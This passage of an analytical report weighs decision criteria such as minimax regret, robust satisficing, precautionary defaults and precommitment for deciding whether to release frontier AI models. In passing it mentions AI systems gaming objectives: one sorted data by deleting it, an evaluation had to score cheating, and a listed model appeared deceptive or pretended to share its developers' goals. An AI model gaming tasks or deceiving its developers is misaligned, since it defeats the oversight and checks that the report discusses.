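The phrase "widest set of circumstances" is ambiguous because the width of a set depends on how we measure it. The operations researcher Martin Starr proposed a related rule, the *domain criterion*, which selects the option that is best for the largest share of probabilities. If we measure the range from 0.001 to 0.2 in equal steps, staged release is best for 88 percent of it. But if we measure it in equal ratios, so that going from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as going from 0.01 to 0.1, full release is best for 61 percent of it.

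Mogensen and Thorstad worry that such a measure reintroduces probabilities. If it shows how likely each value of *p* is to be correct, we can use it to average those values into a single probability, as a Bayesian would. They suggest that a defender of robust satisficing could reply that poor evidence may call for an imprecise belief, in which case no value in the range is the correct one and the measure is not a probability. They are not sure how persuasive this is, since users of these methods often say that the probabilities are unknown, which suggests that a correct one exists. Someone who counts states instead of probabilities cannot give this reply, because exactly one state is true.

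This difficulty does not arise in the release example when the developer uses a fixed target. Full release and staged release both get worse as *p* rises, so the option that can tolerate the higher *p* also succeeds wherever the other does, and the scale makes no difference. The scale would matter if the developer were also uncertain about, for example, how quickly it could stop a staged release, because one option might then tolerate a higher *p* and the other a slower response.

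Mogensen and Thorstad also defend satisficing by comparing probabilities to voters. The domain criterion counts each probability as one vote for the option that does best under it. Suppose a combined tax and subsidy gets 60 percent of the votes and a tax alone gets 40 percent. If someone adds a second, slightly different combination, the 60 percent may split evenly between the two combinations, and the tax alone wins with 40 percent. Satisficing is more like *approval voting*, in which voters support every option they find acceptable, so similar options needn't take votes from each other. A developer could therefore consider several versions of staged release without weakening the case for each.

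This works only if the target is a fixed payoff. Lempert, Popper and Bankes define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of futures, but a target based on regret would bring back menu dependence. Mogensen and Thorstad also argue against defining "good enough" by regret.

### When two options cannot be ranked

All of these criteria except E-admissibility normally end in a choice. A decision maker can instead accept that she cannot rank some options on the evidence. Her preferences are then *incomplete*, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Suppose she prefers an option only when its expected payoff is higher at every accepted probability. If *p* is between 0.001 and 0.2, she prefers staged release to withholding but cannot rank full release against either of them. If the upper limit is 0.5, she cannot rank any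 two of the three.

Incomplete preferences differ from indifference. If staged release became 5 units better in every state, someone who had been indifferent between it and full release would choose it. But someone with incomplete preferences still couldn't rank the two, because full release would have the higher expected payoff whenever *p* was below 0.02.

When developers train a language model, they often ask people to choose the better of two answers, with no option to say that the answers cannot be compared. Someone who cannot compare them may choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that these choices will then look irrational to an AI system that learns from them. They conclude that safe AI systems need to be able to represent incomplete preferences.

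A regulator who allows one borderline release and blocks a similar one may not have been careless. But the developer of the blocked model will reasonably ask why the cases ended differently, and "we could not rank the options" does not answer that question. The regulator still has to decide whether to allow each release, and Elga's pair of bets shows that someone who makes successive choices without ranking the options can miss a guaranteed gain. The regulator could settle such cases with a default, but would need some other reason for choosing it, such as who would suffer if it turned out to be wrong.

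### States that are only partly on the list

In all these methods, a state is either on the list or off it. In their November 2026 paper, Dominitz and Manski instead give each state a *degree of membership* μ(*s*), a number from 0 to 1 for how fully it belongs on the list. A membership of 0 means the state is impossible.

Unlike probabilities, memberships do not have to add up to one, so a developer can raise the membership of one state without changing the others. Dominitz and Manski give an example from economics of the trouble probabilities can cause when nobody has yet thought of a state. Cogley and Sargent (2005) tried to explain why the US central bank was slow to bring down inflation in the 1970s. They treated the bank as a Bayesian choosing between three theories of the economy, starting at the end of 1959. Economists had not yet developed two of those theories then, so Cogley and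 Sargent gave each a probability of 1 percent. Dominitz and Manski think it would have been better to treat the two theories as possibilities that nobody had yet listed.

To use memberships, a developer can multiply each regret by the membership of its state:

choose *c* to minimise max*ₛ* μ(*s*) × *R*(*c*, *s*)

If all three states in the release table have full membership, this rule is the same as ordinary minimax regret and leads to staged release. Suppose the developer doubts that the model is harmless and gives the harmless state a membership of 0.7. The largest weighted regret for withholding falls from 100 to 70, while for staged release it stays at 80, so the developer withholds the model. The choice changes from staged release to withholding when the membership falls below 0.8.

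Dominitz and Manski propose three tests for any criterion that uses memberships. It should respect dominance, it should ignore states with zero membership, and if it selects the option that is best in some state, it should still select that option when the state's membership is raised. Weighted minimax regret passes all three, but weighted maximin can fail the last two. In the release table, it fails the second test if the catastrophic flaw has zero membership. Every option then has a lowest weighted payoff of zero, so they all tie, whereas deleting the flaw's column would lead to staged release.

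To see the other failure, add 1,001 to every payoff, which doesn't change the differences between them. Give the minor flaw a membership of 0.5 and the other states full membership. Weighted maximin selects staged release, whose lowest weighted payoff is 525.5, against 500.5 for withholding. Now raise the membership of the minor flaw to 1. Staged release is the best option in that state, yet the choice switches to withholding, by 1,001 to 921. (Dominitz and Manski's own example of this failure uses negative payoffs, with which it cannot occur, but the failure is real when payoffs are positive.)

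In one version of the method, memberships are nearly the same as probabilities. If the developer adds up the weighted payoffs for each option and chooses the highest total, memberships of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 lead to the same choice as probabilities of 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625. Under weighted regret, however, memberships have no equivalent probabilities.

The method also allows a *residual state* for everything nobody has listed. Its payoffs are unknown, but the developer may be able to set limits on them. Suppose that in the residual state withholding would be best and staged release could be up to 500 units worse. If the residual state has a membership above 0.2, the largest weighted regret for staged release is more than 100, and the developer withholds the model. Dominitz and Manski use such limits to derive a version of the precautionary principle.

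A membership of 0.2 is harder to interpret. Ramsey could measure a credence by the odds at which someone would bet, but no comparable test exists for memberships. Dominitz and Manski say the main open question is whether decision makers will find the idea useful, and they plan to ask some. Until such numbers can be checked, a developer that based a safety commitment on them would be asking the public to trust its judgement, much as it would with an unsupported probability.

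### How to choose between the criteria

The criteria give different answers to the same table, and most of the answers depend on a number that somebody has to supply.

| Criterion | Choice in the example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Withholding | A state in which withholding costs more than 80 |
| Minimax regret | Staged release | Removing full release from the list |
| Hurwicz | Withholding if α is below 0.53 | A higher α (staged release, then full release above 0.97) |
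| Maxmin expected utility, *p* from 0.001 to 0.2 | Staged release | An upper limit above 0.45 |
| E-admissibility, *p* from 0.001 to 0.2 | Full or staged release | A lower limit above 0.025 |
| Robust satisficing, target of 40 | Staged release | A target above 64 (full release) |

The criteria mostly rule out full release. To justify it, the developer would have to put nearly all the weight on the best case, act on a probability of catastrophe below 0.025, or set a very demanding target. People who could never agree on a probability might still agree to reject those justifications. The developer would then have to choose between staged release and withholding.

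Even that agreement depends on the payoffs. Staged release does well because it limits the damage from a catastrophic flaw to 80 units. If the damage were 900 units, both minimax regret and maxmin expected utility with an upper limit of 0.2 would lead to withholding. Staging might limit the damage this little if someone needs the model only once to make a pathogen. For such a harm, finding out whether the early stages would reveal the flaw in time may be more useful than arguing about how likely the flaw is.

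We cannot easily learn from experience which criterion is best. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that policies with very long-term effects have no track record yet, and that if we knew what worked over such periods, we would not be so deeply uncertain. Dominitz and Manski note that decision theory also gives no reason to consider any of the main criteria more intelligent than the others.

Choosing between these criteria is a value judgement because they treat the people affected differently. Under maximin, the loss to a patient who could have had a new drug a year earlier doesn't count if the release could harm someone else more. Under minimax regret, that loss counts as much as an equal harm to someone else. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that values are unavoidable when science cannot determine what a policy would do. Maximising expected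 utility doesn't solve the problem, because the people affected may reject the developer's probabilities.

A developer that chooses its criterion after filling in the table can find a respectable argument for any of the three options. To show that it did not choose the criterion to get a particular answer, it would have to name the criterion and the numbers that go with it before knowing which option they favoured.

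## Does precaution justify withholding an AI system by default?

The *precautionary principle* is a family of principles that permit or require protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm or knows its probability. In one of its best-known statements, governments at the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro declared that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces the idea partly to past mistakes. Regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos, for example, because it had not been proved, and by the time scientists had established the link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

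### Three principles under one name

The Rio declaration is a weak form of the principle. It rules out using a lack of proof of danger as an argument for doing nothing, but it doesn't specify what to do. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous, points out that this form need not rule out such experiments. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the weak form trivial because everyone already follows it. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that regulators who rely on cost-benefit analysis do not, since that method cannot support action without probabilities. Steel has the better case, because the sceptics whom Tokson answers use the argument that the Rio declaration excludes when they want the state to leave AI alone on the grounds that estimates of catastrophe are controversial.

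A stronger form of precaution shifts the burden of proof. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread in Wisconsin and agreed that the proponent of an activity, not the public, should bear this burden. For AI, this means a developer can't release a model until it shows, to a stated standard, that the model is safe enough. Withholding is then a default that evidence can override, and it matters mainly when the evidence is inconclusive. If testers can't tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, a regulator must block its release under this rule, but would have to allow it if blocking required proof of danger.

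The burden of proof also affects how much evidence there is. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri notes that a company has a reason not to look for harm if it can sell its product until someone proves the product harmful. She suggests sharing the burden, so that opponents must first offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the company must then supply information about its product.

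The strongest form of precaution prohibits any option that could lead to a sufficiently bad outcome. The philosopher Martin Peterson stated a version in 2003 that excludes any option with any chance of an outcome below a fixed limit. With a limit of −50, this removes full release (−1,000) and staged release (−80) from the earlier payoff table and leaves only withholding. This is a rule because nobody reweighs the case once the condition holds. The developer could avoid the prohibition only by showing that the bad outcome was impossible.

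Withholding a system by default becomes a prohibition in practice if no developer can meet the standard of proof for release. A regulator might require tests to show that a determined attacker will succeed less than once in a hundred million attempts, but even a run of tests with no failures can't show that. Toxicologists use a standard that companies can meet. They take a dose that animals tolerate, divide it by a safety factor, usually 100, and treat the result as acceptable for people until they have better information. A regulator could similarly treat a model as dangerous if it comes within a stated margin of a worrying test score, and drop that assumption if a more thorough test shows otherwise.

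### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Anyone who withholds a model because of the worst that could happen is using maximin, which gives absurd advice in cases such as Harsanyi's flight to Chicago. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using it only when four conditions hold. He took the first three from Rawls and added the last himself:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
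2. The decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. A householder who pays a small premium gives up little and avoids ruin.

Frontier AI largely meets the condition about probabilities, since even the researchers who modelled cyberattacks for SaferAI do not yet recommend basing decisions on their exact numbers. But Tokson, who recommends maximin for AI, also argues that experts' estimates of extinction risk rest on relevant precedents. The more a regulator trusts such estimates, the less reason it has to use maximin. In the release example, a regulator that accepted a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic flaw would expect payoffs of −18 from full release and 53 from staged release. It would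 then choose staged release, whereas maximin leads to withholding.

The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. Almost everyone in the debate expects large benefits from AI, and many people would not consider a faster cure for a common disease a small gain. However, a release decision usually concerns one model, and often a delay of only a few months. A developer that holds back a slightly better version of a widely used model gives up much less than a country that bans AI. The economist Jonathan Aldred takes the condition to mean instead that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Extinction would then meet the condition, however large the benefits. But this brings back Harsanyi's problem, because even a tiny chance of extinction would outweigh any benefit unless the regulator could dismiss that chance as unrealistic.

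An epidemic that kills millions is an unacceptable outcome, so full release of a model that might cause one meets the third condition. Staged release may not meet it if the early stages would limit the damage to something a society could recover from. In that case, the condition supports a ban on full release only. The minimum that maximin guarantees must also be acceptable, and it may not be if withholding the model has its own dangers.

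Tokson and his opponents disagree about whether the threats are realistic. Tokson says that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10 percent or more. That may overstate the agreement. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent put the chance that high, depending on how the question was worded. Tokson also points to small failures of the same general kind, such as a system that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it all. His opponents answer that extinction through AI is too unlike any past event for history to be a guide.

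The bioethicist David Resnik offers a useful test that asks whether scientific arguments, such as precedents or a mechanism that fits what we know, make a threat plausible, without asking how probable it is. This favours judging threats one at a time. For example, a model that fails basic questions about laboratory work is not a realistic source of help with a pathogen, even if its developer's next model might be.

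Gardiner's conditions therefore support withholding some models but not a general ban. Gardiner thinks disagreements about climate policy are mostly about whether the conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable. The same seems true of AI.

Critics say that Gardiner's principle is too narrow or unnecessary. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several practices from navigation match our intuitions about precaution better than his principle does. The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that someone who treats all outcomes as equally probable and maximises expected utility will reach the same decisions as Gardiner's principle wherever its conditions hold, and can also decide cases where they don't. But the probabilities then depend on how one divides up the outcomes, as with the Laplace criterion, so Bognar's method needs a judgement about how to divide them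 that Gardiner's doesn't.

### Peterson's impossibility results

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), Peterson also argued that no version of the principle can reasonably be applied to decisions that may have fatal outcomes, and he proved two theorems to support this.

One theorem concerns a principle with two parts. If one option is more likely than another to cause a catastrophe, choose the other. If they are equally likely to cause one, treat them as equally good. Peterson showed that this conflicts with a *covariance condition*, which holds that, other things being equal, an option is better if its bad outcomes are less likely. Suppose a developer has two release plans:

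| Chance | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| 2% | One million deaths | One billion deaths |
| 1% | One billion deaths | One million deaths |

Each plan has a 3 percent chance of catastrophe, so the plans are equally good under the precautionary principle. But plan A is plan B with the probabilities of the two catastrophes swapped, so that the worse one is less likely. The covariance condition therefore makes plan A better, which contradicts the precautionary principle.

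A defender can drop the part about equal chances and prefer plan A because the worse catastrophe is less likely. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, allows that a proponent of precaution may appeal to other considerations when the chances are equal. This removes the contradiction, but the underlying insensitivity to scale remains. Under the remaining part, a 3 percent chance of a billion deaths is still preferable to a 3.1 percent chance of a million.

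Peterson's other theorem uses a weaker principle, which he thought no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject. It rules out an option only if that option is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause a catastrophe, the two catastrophes would be equally bad, and neither chance is negligible. This principle conflicts with the *Archimedean condition*, which holds that better chances of ordinary benefits can make up for some increase in the chance of a fatal outcome. Suppose the chance of an epidemic is 5 percent with full release and 2 percent with staged release, but full release is far more likely to produce a cure for a common disease. If three percentage points count as "sufficiently more", the principle rules out full release however many people the cure would save.

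In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem asked whether these theorems apply to the cases precaution is meant for. Peterson assumed that people can compare the likelihoods of all the relevant events, which they often can't do under deep uncertainty. He also assumed that they can weigh any outcome against any other, but Boyer-Kassem replied that fatal and nonfatal outcomes may be *incommensurable*, meaning that no amount of one makes up for the other. Peterson sketched an answer, but Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could rework the theorem to cover such cases.

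Stewart reworked the argument with weaker assumptions, and the contradiction remains. He does not assume that people can rank their options, only that they find at least one option acceptable in any set they face. He also allows some events to be incomparable in likelihood. His very weak version of the Archimedean condition requires only that, in at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, the option that is sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe is still acceptable. Calling an option "acceptable" doesn't imply that it is "at least as good" as another, so someone who thinks a cure and an epidemic are incommensurable can still use the word.

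The conditions are so weak that the proof is almost immediate. The principle rules out the more dangerous option in every such pair, but the condition requires that option to be acceptable in at least one case. Stewart's result therefore shows that defenders of this kind of precaution must refuse every trade of this sort, and that they can't avoid this by appealing to incommensurable values. It doesn't show that precaution is irrational.

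The conflict over plans A and B would not arise if uncertainty were so deep that nobody could say which of any two separate events was more likely, because the covariance condition would then never apply. But people who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe can usually still make some comparisons, such as that a model's safeguards are more likely to fail after a year of attacks than on the first day.

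Stewart also describes precautionary rules that the theorems don't rule out, because these rules consider trade-offs and precaution one after the other. One rule first keeps the options that are E-admissible, meaning that each is best at some accepted probability, and then selects the one with the highest minimum expected payoff. If the probability of a catastrophic flaw in the release example is between 0.001 and 0.2, full and staged release are E-admissible and the rule selects staged release. If the probability could be as high as 0.5, all three options are E-admissible and the rule selects withholding. Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected utility, which leads to withholding in both cases. A developer can therefore follow a precautionary rule without contradicting itself, but it has to decide whether precaution or trade-offs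 come first.

Peterson would keep precaution as a guide to belief. As *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* explains, he recommends that decision makers prefer false alarms to missed dangers and take all expert views into account. A regulator who followed this advice would treat an ambiguous test result as a sign of danger, but would still need another principle to decide whether to block the release.

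### When withholding is dangerous too

In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein argues that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent. These forms require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Since regulation creates risks too, they forbid both regulating and not regulating.

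AI developers often make a similar argument about their rivals. Suppose there is a fourth state, in which a less careful company will take the lead unless the developer releases its model. Withholding does harm in that state, so a payoff of zero now stands for withholding when no such rival exists, rather than withholding in every state.

| Option | Harmless | Minor flaw | Catastrophic flaw | Careless rival |
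|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 20 | −1,000 | −50 |
| Staged release | 70 | 50 | −80 | −100 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | −300 |

Staged release now has the best worst outcome, at −100 against −1,000 and −300 for the other two options, so maximin selects it instead of withholding. Minimax regret also selects it, since its largest regret is 80, against 1,000 and 250 for the others. Peterson's prohibition with a limit of −50 removes all three options, which is the paralysis that Sunstein describes.

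Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacked an unusual version of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that in well-known historical cases the risks of acting and of not acting were far from equal. This reply is stronger for asbestos than for AI, where a careless release and a careless rival could both be severe dangers.

Steel's answer is *proportionality*, which has two parts. A version of the precautionary principle must not recommend against the precaution it calls for, and the decision maker should choose the least costly of the precautions it consistently recommends. To find a suitable version, Steel starts from a safety target and looks for the lowest standard of evidence that doesn't produce contradictory advice.

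Suppose the target is to avoid any loss greater than 50. If the regulator counts every danger it can imagine, both the flaw and the rival count, and no option meets the target. If it requires test results or documented conduct, the flaw may count because testers have seen the model give dangerous help, while the rival may not because nobody has shown that it is close behind or that its safeguards are worse. Withholding is then the only option left. If the evidence for both dangers is equally good, a higher standard of evidence won't exclude one without the other, and the regulator has to change the target. Allowing losses of up to 200, for example, would leave staged release as the only option.

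A developer who justifies a release by pointing to a careless rival should have to meet the same standard of evidence as someone who warns of a catastrophe. The developer should also have to show that the release would stop the rival from leading, because it can just as easily make the rival hurry. Without such a standard, two companies could each name the other as the careless rival, and both could release models that neither would have released alone.

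Another reply is that the two kinds of danger are not equally well understood. Dominitz and Manski cite the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who consider a choice between an option with familiar consequences and one that depends heavily on things nobody has thought of. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of only the known risks will make the unfamiliar option look better than it is. A release that gives many people a new ability is an unfamiliar option in this sense. Withholding is the familiar option only if the world stays much the same in the meantime, which it may not during a fast race between developers.

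### What waiting can buy

Only some mistakes can be corrected later. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back published weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model. Even a withdrawn model may already have given someone instructions for making a pathogen.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why irreversibility matters even to someone who only wants to maximise expected value. Their example was developing a wild area. If developers build now, nobody can restore the area later, but if they wait, they can still build after learning more about what it is worth. Waiting therefore has its own value, now usually called an *option value*, which a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

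In the release example with only the first three states, suppose a minor flaw has a probability of 0.1 and a catastrophic flaw a probability of 0.02. Full release now has an expected payoff of 70, the highest of the three options. If a six-month study would show for certain whether the model has a catastrophic flaw, the developer could wait for the result, then withhold the model if it does and release it fully otherwise. This plan has an expected payoff of 90 before subtracting any loss from the delay, so the developer should wait if that loss is less than 20.

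The calculation can be useful even without an agreed probability. If the probability of a catastrophic flaw is anywhere between 0.001 and 0.2, the study is worth between 1 and 34 units more than the best immediate choice. People who can't agree on the probability should still be able to agree to accept a delay that loses less than 1 unit and to refuse one that loses more than 34.

This argument justifies waiting only if the developer will learn something or use the time to make the model safer. No real test gives certainty, and for rare failures that only a determined attacker would find, even a good test may not exist. If six more months of testing would leave everyone as unsure as before, the wait has no option value. Withholding can also have irreversible effects, since a patient may die before a new drug arrives and a developer that loses its lead may not regain it. Staged release may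 be a better way to learn if the early stages would reveal the danger while it is still small.

### Harm that someone can repair

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Bronwyn Howell (2024) rejects the attempt to prevent all serious harm in advance. Howell argues that risk management assumes regulators know what could go wrong, which they cannot know for generative AI because the systems change constantly and people use them in complex settings. Howell also considers some harm inevitable while society learns, and therefore recommends rules for particular uses instead of general rules for the technology, along with ways to remedy harm when it occurs, including insurance.

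Releasing an AI system and relying on rules for its use and compensation for victims is a good approach to many of the harms that AI can cause. If a hospital's AI system leaves an allergy out of a patient's record, rules for medical software can require a doctor to check the record, and an insurer can compensate the patient. The hospital and its insurer can also learn from the errors what to change. Withholding the underlying model by default would prevent this harm, but it would also deprive everyone else of the model.

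The approach works poorly when the harm is too large for anyone to repair. No developer or insurer could compensate the victims of a global epidemic, and a company that can lose no more than it owns has too little reason to prevent damage far beyond that amount. Rules for particular uses also do little to stop criminals, who would make a pathogen without permission. Howell is right that nobody can foresee every harm, but that is no reason to ignore a catastrophic harm that testers have already identified.

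### When a default against release is defensible

Precaution can justify withholding a particular model by default, but the conditions are fairly demanding. Evidence must show a realistic route from that model to grave harm, such as test results showing that it can help a novice through the difficult steps of making a pathogen. The harm must also be impossible to reverse or compensate for. Otherwise, Howell's remedies are likely to be less burdensome.

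Precaution justifies withholding an AI system by default only if withholding does not have an equally bad worst case. If there is good evidence that a careless rival would take the lead, the default may have to allow staged release. The default should also be no stricter than the safety target requires. If keeping the weights private and vetting users would meet that target, a regulator has no precautionary reason to forbid release to vetted users.

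The regulator must say in advance what evidence would be enough to lift the default and who will judge it, and the developer must be able to produce that evidence. The developer might have to show, for example, that the failure of any single safeguard would not give a novice serious help. If the default had a review date, the regulator would have to ask whether anyone was still learning from the delay.

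If the evidence is still inconclusive when the delay ends, someone has to lose out because of the uncertainty, and there is a moral reason why it should usually be the developer. The philosopher Stephen John argues that governments have a stronger duty not to harm people than to benefit them. Simon Caney, also a philosopher, objects to gambling on climate change partly because the people who would gain from the gamble are mostly not those who would suffer if it failed. Similarly, a developer gains directly from a release that may harm people who had no say in it. This reason is weaker when the public would also gain a great deal, as the patients waiting for a cure would. A regulator that keeps the default in place should be able to explain to those patients what it expects to learn from the delay.

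## Why bind oneself to a rule instead of judging each case?

There are four reasons to decide in advance, each resting on its own assumptions. The objection is that a developer could wait until a model is finished and then apply maximin, minimax regret or a precautionary default to everything it knows. A rule fixed months earlier would then seem either to add nothing, because it leads to the same choice, or to make the developer act against its own judgement on the basis of older information.

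### When others act on the announcement

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a policymaker who always does what is best at the time can end up worse off than one who follows a rule. This can happen even if everyone agrees on the goal and the policymaker knows exactly what each action will do, because people base their decisions on what they expect the policymaker to do later. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. If people believed the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will find it best to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

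The same thing can happen with a safety test. Suppose companies A and B are developing similar models. On date 1, A announces that it will spend six months testing its model before release. B then decides whether to spend those months on safeguards or to rush its own model out. On date 2, when B can no longer change its decision, A decides whether to run the test. The invented payoffs below are A's and include the benefits and harms to society, which A cares about, as well as its profits.

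| | B takes its time | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A runs the test | 60 | 10 |
| A skips the test | 70 | 20 |

On date 2, A gains 10 units by skipping the test, whatever B has done, because A thinks it would lose more from the delay than the test is likely to save. If B expects A to skip the test, it rushes to avoid losing its customers, and A ends up with 20. If A could bind itself to run the test, B would take its time and A would get 60. On date 1, A's best plan is therefore to announce the test and run it, but once B has relied on the announcement, A would rather skip the test and get 70. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, meaning that a plan that was best when it was announced is no longer best when it has to be carried out.

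Kydland and Prescott's two-period proof has the same structure. The later policy has a direct effect, here a loss of 10, but expecting it also changes what others do earlier, here for a gain of 50. Someone who decides afresh on date 2 counts only the direct effect, because the others have already acted.

A's goals have not changed and it has thought about the future, so it is not giving in to temptation. Kydland and Prescott stress that shortsightedness does not cause the problem, and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that it arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict. A more patient or public-spirited chief executive would therefore not solve it. A needs something that prevents it from skipping the test or penalizes it for doing so, such as a law or an outside body that can block the release. Concern for its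 reputation may be enough if A expects to make many such announcements, but not if it thinks one release will decide the race.

New information, however, can justify a change of plan. Suppose A learns between the two dates that the test questions leaked into its training data, so the result would be meaningless. A can skip the test without inconsistency, because it would have been happy to include this exception in the announcement. It would not have included "unless B has slowed down", because that would have removed B's reason to slow down. A developer that wants to abandon a commitment can be asked whether it would have announced the exception at the start.

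The argument holds only if other people respond to the commitment. If B would rush anyway, A loses 10 units by running the test and gains nothing. A promise also doesn't make a hidden flaw in the model less likely. The argument would still hold if the failure probability were known, although uncertainty about it makes it harder for B to tell a good excuse from a bad one.

### When the judge has a stake

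In 1995 the economist Linda Babcock and her colleagues asked pairs of students to settle a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Some students learned which side they were on before they read the evidence, and others learned it only afterwards. Among pairs who knew their sides from the start, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of the others. Students who already knew their side probably interpreted the same evidence in its favour.

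A developer that interprets its own test results has an interest in release, and thin evidence gives it more room to read them favourably. In the earlier five-step example, a developer and a critic used equally defensible figures and reached results on opposite sides of the threshold. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol similarly depended on how METR scored cheating. A developer can therefore pick the convenient number without lying. If it fixes the scoring method before the test, it has to choose without knowing which method will favour release.

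This helps less when the developer writes the rule itself, since it knows from the start that it will want to release its models and can set a lax threshold. An outsider can set a stricter one. But an independent evaluator who judged each case would remove the same conflict of interest, so the argument is mainly a reason to take the decision away from the developer, whether by a rule or by other means.

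Standards can also drift without anyone noticing. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists what people in 2020 might have called grounds for pausing AI development, such as a model that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' goals. According to the post, models have now done or nearly done everything on the list. People may have lowered their standards, or they may have learned that these behaviours were less dangerous than they had seemed. It is hard to tell which without a threshold set in 2020, and a list made afterwards can be biased.

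### When data are scarce

A crude rule can also predict better than a detailed model. Statisticians divide a model's expected error into *bias*, *variance* and noise that no model could remove. Bias is how far the predictions would be off on average over many samples of data. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next. A model with many adjustable parts usually has little bias, but when there is little data, it fits random features of the sample and so has high variance.

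Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers get past a model's safeguards in 8 percent of attempts on chemistry questions and 12 percent on biology questions. Testers don't know these rates and make 25 attempts on each subject. If they estimate each rate separately, their typical error is 6.0 percentage points. If they pool all 50 attempts and use one figure for both subjects, their typical error is 4.7 points, even though a single figure cannot be right for both. Separate estimates become more accurate above 112 attempts per subject. With 1,000 attempts per subject, their typical error is 0.9 points, compared with 2.1 for the pooled estimate.

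The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that simple rules of thumb suit uncertain environments for this reason, and not only because they save effort. Haldane and Madouros (2012) applied his ideas to banks in *The dog and the frisbee*. The title refers to a dog that catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays constant, without calculating wind or spin.

Regulators require banks to hold capital, which absorbs losses. The *leverage ratio* is capital divided by total assets, so a bank with $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets has a ratio of 4 percent. The *risk-weighted ratio* gives safer assets less weight. If the weights reduce the same bank's assets to $40 billion, its risk-weighted ratio is 10 percent. From 2004, international rules encouraged banks to calculate weights with their own models, which generally lowered the capital they needed. A large bank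 might estimate thousands of parameters for these models from 20 or 30 years of data.

Haldane and Madouros, both of the Bank of England, studied about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis that followed, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. Those 37 had started with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors' ratios, a statistically significant difference. The two groups' risk-weighted capital ratios did not differ significantly.

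But among about 8,500 mostly small US banks, of which 442 failed, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio did. Haldane and Madouros suggested that risks may be easier to model at small banks, or that the leverage ratio may have lost its predictive value because US regulators already enforced it, which encouraged banks to buy riskier assets. To test the effect of scarce data, they predicted failures among these banks from random samples. With a sample of 100 banks, a model with five indicators did worse than any one of those indicators alone, and worse than assuming the same failure rate for every bank.

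Later work supports a weaker conclusion. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) tested simple thresholds on 76 large banks. The leverage ratio was again the best single predictor of failure and the risk-weighted ratio the worst. But to identify more than 80 percent of the banks that failed, it was better to flag any bank that fell below any one of three thresholds, for leverage, risk-weighted capital and stable funding. In North America, where regulators had enforced a leverage ratio before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratio did better than the leverage ratio. This fits *Goodhart's law*, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure, though Buckmann and colleagues note that regional differences in risk could also explain it.

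*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic, Gigerenzer and colleagues, 2021) likewise claims only that simple methods can sometimes do better, especially when data are limited. Kwak (2012) describes the opposing view, that a complicated world needs complicated rules. Three thresholds are still simple compared with thousands of parameters, so the bank evidence favours a few crude measures over either extreme, though this evidence comes from a single crisis.

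AI developers have much less data than banks, which strengthens the case against elaborate risk models. But researchers could see that leverage mattered by comparing banks that failed with banks that survived. Nobody can make a similar comparison between AI models that caused a catastrophe and models that did not, so the argument doesn't show which simple test a developer should use. A proof that some rule is robust doesn't settle this either, because it holds only within its own formal model. Haldane and Madouros argued for simple rules over complex ones, but they did not argue for replacing judgement with rules. They wanted bank supervisors to use more judgement, with fewer but more experienced staff and a shorter rulebook.

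### When outsiders have to check

A police officer can more easily check whether a driver exceeded 70 miles per hour than whether the driver kept to a reasonable speed. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to compare specific rules with broad principles. Rules are usually cheaper to enforce, and they let companies know in advance what the regulator will accept.

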